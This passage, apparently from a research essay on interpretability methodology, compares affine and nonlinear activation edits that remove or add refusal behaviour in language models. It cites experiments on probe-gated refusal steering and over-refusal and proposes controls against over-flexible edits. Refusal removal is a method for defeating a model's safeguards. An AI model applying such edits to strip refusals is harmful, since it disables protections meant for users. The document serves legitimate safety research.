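where g is a small nonlinear network. Fixing g at zero gives the affine edit. If everything else stays the same and both versions are well trained, any difference in performance comes from g.

Another experiment by Bosco and Srinivasan shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. To make Falcon-Mamba refuse disguised harmful requests, they added a refusal direction only when a linear probe detected harm. The probe's threshold made the edit nonlinear as a whole. The edit lowered the share of harmful replies from 98% to 5% and left over-refusal unchanged at 12%. Adding the direction to every prompt also lowered harmful replies to 5%, but it raised over-refusal to 86%.

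The nonlinear edit's large apparent advantage is over a linear edit that used a single vector at one strength. An affine edit could have raised the refusal component by different amounts for different prompts. Most of the benefit also seems to have come from the threshold, since a fixed refusal message triggered by the same probe performed about as well as the steering. The experiment added refusals, so it doesn't show that a threshold would help to remove them.

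### Limiting the nonlinear edit

A flexible enough edit can produce almost any behaviour, so its success may not be evidence of how the model represents refusal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

If the proposed algorithm computes an intermediate value, such as whether two words match, researchers look for a reversible map that turns the network's activation into new coordinates, some of which represent that value. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, convert the result back into an activation, and let the network finish running. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's would, they conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

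Sutter and colleagues showed that with an unrestricted map, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

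Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and store whatever value the algorithm requires. Because every output can be produced by some activation, reversing the map after the swap can give an activation that produces the right output. The test therefore succeeds even if the network never computes the proposed value.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models whose task was to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. With these maps, the test succeeded almost perfectly even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, a large nonlinear map worked at every stage of training, while a linear map approached perfect results only once the model had learned the task. This suggests that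 the linear map was closer to what the model had learned, although they say they can't justify that intuition formally.

The theorem is about causal abstraction, but an unrestricted concept eraser has the same freedom. It could replace the activation of each refused prompt with one that leads to an answer, while leaving the activations of all other prompts unchanged. This would end every refusal in the test without any damage, even if the model had no single representation of refusal.

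Affine maps also need limits, because an unrestricted one could memorise a few hundred training prompts. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear map can send up to 4,096 linearly independent activations to any chosen targets. Bosco and Srinivasan saw a milder version of this problem when they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Even random directions in the first model could map to directions with cosines as high as 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction. They therefore repeated their main tests with a rotation, which cannot reshape the space to create such a match.

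Researchers have no agreed way to decide when a nonlinear edit is too flexible. They could plot performance against the size of the nonlinear network to see whether a small one beats the best affine edit. They could also adapt a control from earlier research on probes by choosing half of the refused prompts at random and training the same edit to make the model answer that half and refuse the rest. If this arbitrary task is as easy as removing refusal, the edit is flexible enough to memorise prompts, so its success on the training prompts is weak evidence about refusal.

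### Testing unseen kinds of refusal

Testing on new prompts is a further safeguard, because memorising the training prompts doesn't help with new ones. The new prompts should differ from the training set in more than wording. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map mostly failed when they tested it on sentences containing names that weren't in its training data.

The ranking of methods can also change on unfamiliar prompts. Goyal and Daumé steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many more harmless requests it answered, both on prompts like those in training and on a different benchmark.

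| Linear method | Familiar prompts | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from a linear probe | +10 points | +32 points |
| Ablation at right angles to the harm direction | +9 points | +57 points |
| Vector trained on example replies | +4 points | −21 points |

The first two methods performed almost equally on familiar prompts but very differently on the new benchmark, where the third made over-refusal worse. A nonlinear edit's lead over an affine one could change just as much from one set of prompts to another.

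Researchers could leave out one kind of refusal at a time, train the linear and nonlinear edits on the rest, and test both on the kind left out. The kinds might include refusals of harmful requests, refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals that follow an instruction. If both edits fail on the missing kind, that kind of refusal may depend on a separate part of the model. If only the nonlinear edit succeeds, it is less likely to have memorised the training prompts.

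The uncertainty in such a test depends on the number of kinds of prompt as well as the number of prompts. For each of eight categories of harm, Bosco and Srinivasan trained harm detectors 15 times without that category, which gave 120 results. They treated these as eight independent results because the 15 runs for each category shared the same test prompts.

### A hypothetical comparison

Suppose method A is affine and leaves 8% of refusals with 1% damage, while method B is nonlinear and leaves 3% with 9% damage. These figures are invented. Method B stops more refusals and method A does less damage, so neither is better on both measures. We could combine them into one score:

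score = refusals left + w × damage

The scores are 8 + w for A and 3 + 9w for B, so B scores lower when w is below 0.625 and A scores lower when w is above it. The choice of w depends on how much someone cares about damage, not on how the model represents refusal.

The difference in refusals could also be due to chance. If the researchers used 100 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates are about 4% to 15% for A and 1% to 8.5% for B. Running both methods on the same prompts gives a more sensitive test. If all three prompts refused under B are also refused under A, the methods differ on five prompts, and B does better on all of them. If the methods were equally good, one of them would do better on all five about one time in 16.

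A larger sample would settle that question but not the trade-off. To settle the trade-off, the researchers should adjust the strength of the two methods until both leave the same share of refusals. The table shows three possible results, all consistent with the original figures.

| Possible result | Damage from A with 3% of refusals left | Damage from B with 8% left | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
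| 1 | 4% | 3% | A at both levels |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5% | B at both levels |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | A with 8% left, B with 3% left |

Even the second result wouldn't show that a nonlinear edit is needed. If A removed only one direction, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with more dimensions. Suppose a five-dimensional affine edit, trained on the same examples, leaves 3% of refusals with 8% damage. That is slightly better than B, so the nonlinear edit only looked better because A removed too few dimensions.

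If B still clearly outperformed every affine edit the researchers tried, they would need to check B's replies for coherence, train it on the arbitrary task, and test it on unseen kinds of refusal. If B passed those checks, that would be strong evidence that a nonlinear edit is needed for that model and that level of damage. A better affine edit might still exist, but the researchers could reasonably expect that it doesn't.

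### What would count against the need

An affine edit that stops every tested kind of coherent refusal and does little damage of any sort would be the clearest evidence that nonlinear removal isn't needed. One such edit would be enough to show this for a given model, even if a nonlinear edit did slightly better. Qwen3 14B would be a good model to test because linear edits have done so badly on it.

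A direct comparison in which the two edits perform about equally well could also be evidence against a nonlinear advantage. A small experiment can miss a large difference, so failing to find one isn't enough. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as equal. If both edits leave 3% of refusals and the limit is 2 percentage points, they would need about 560 prompts for each edit to have 95% confidence that the true difference is within the limit. They would also need a limit for each kind of damage.

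A test that takes less work starts with a successful nonlinear edit. Researchers could record the activations before and after the edit, fit an affine map in a limited number of dimensions to the changes, and apply that map in place of the edit. If the map works as well on new kinds of refusal, the nonlinear part wasn't needed. A failure would be less informative, because the affine map that best imitates a nonlinear edit may not be the one that best removes refusal.
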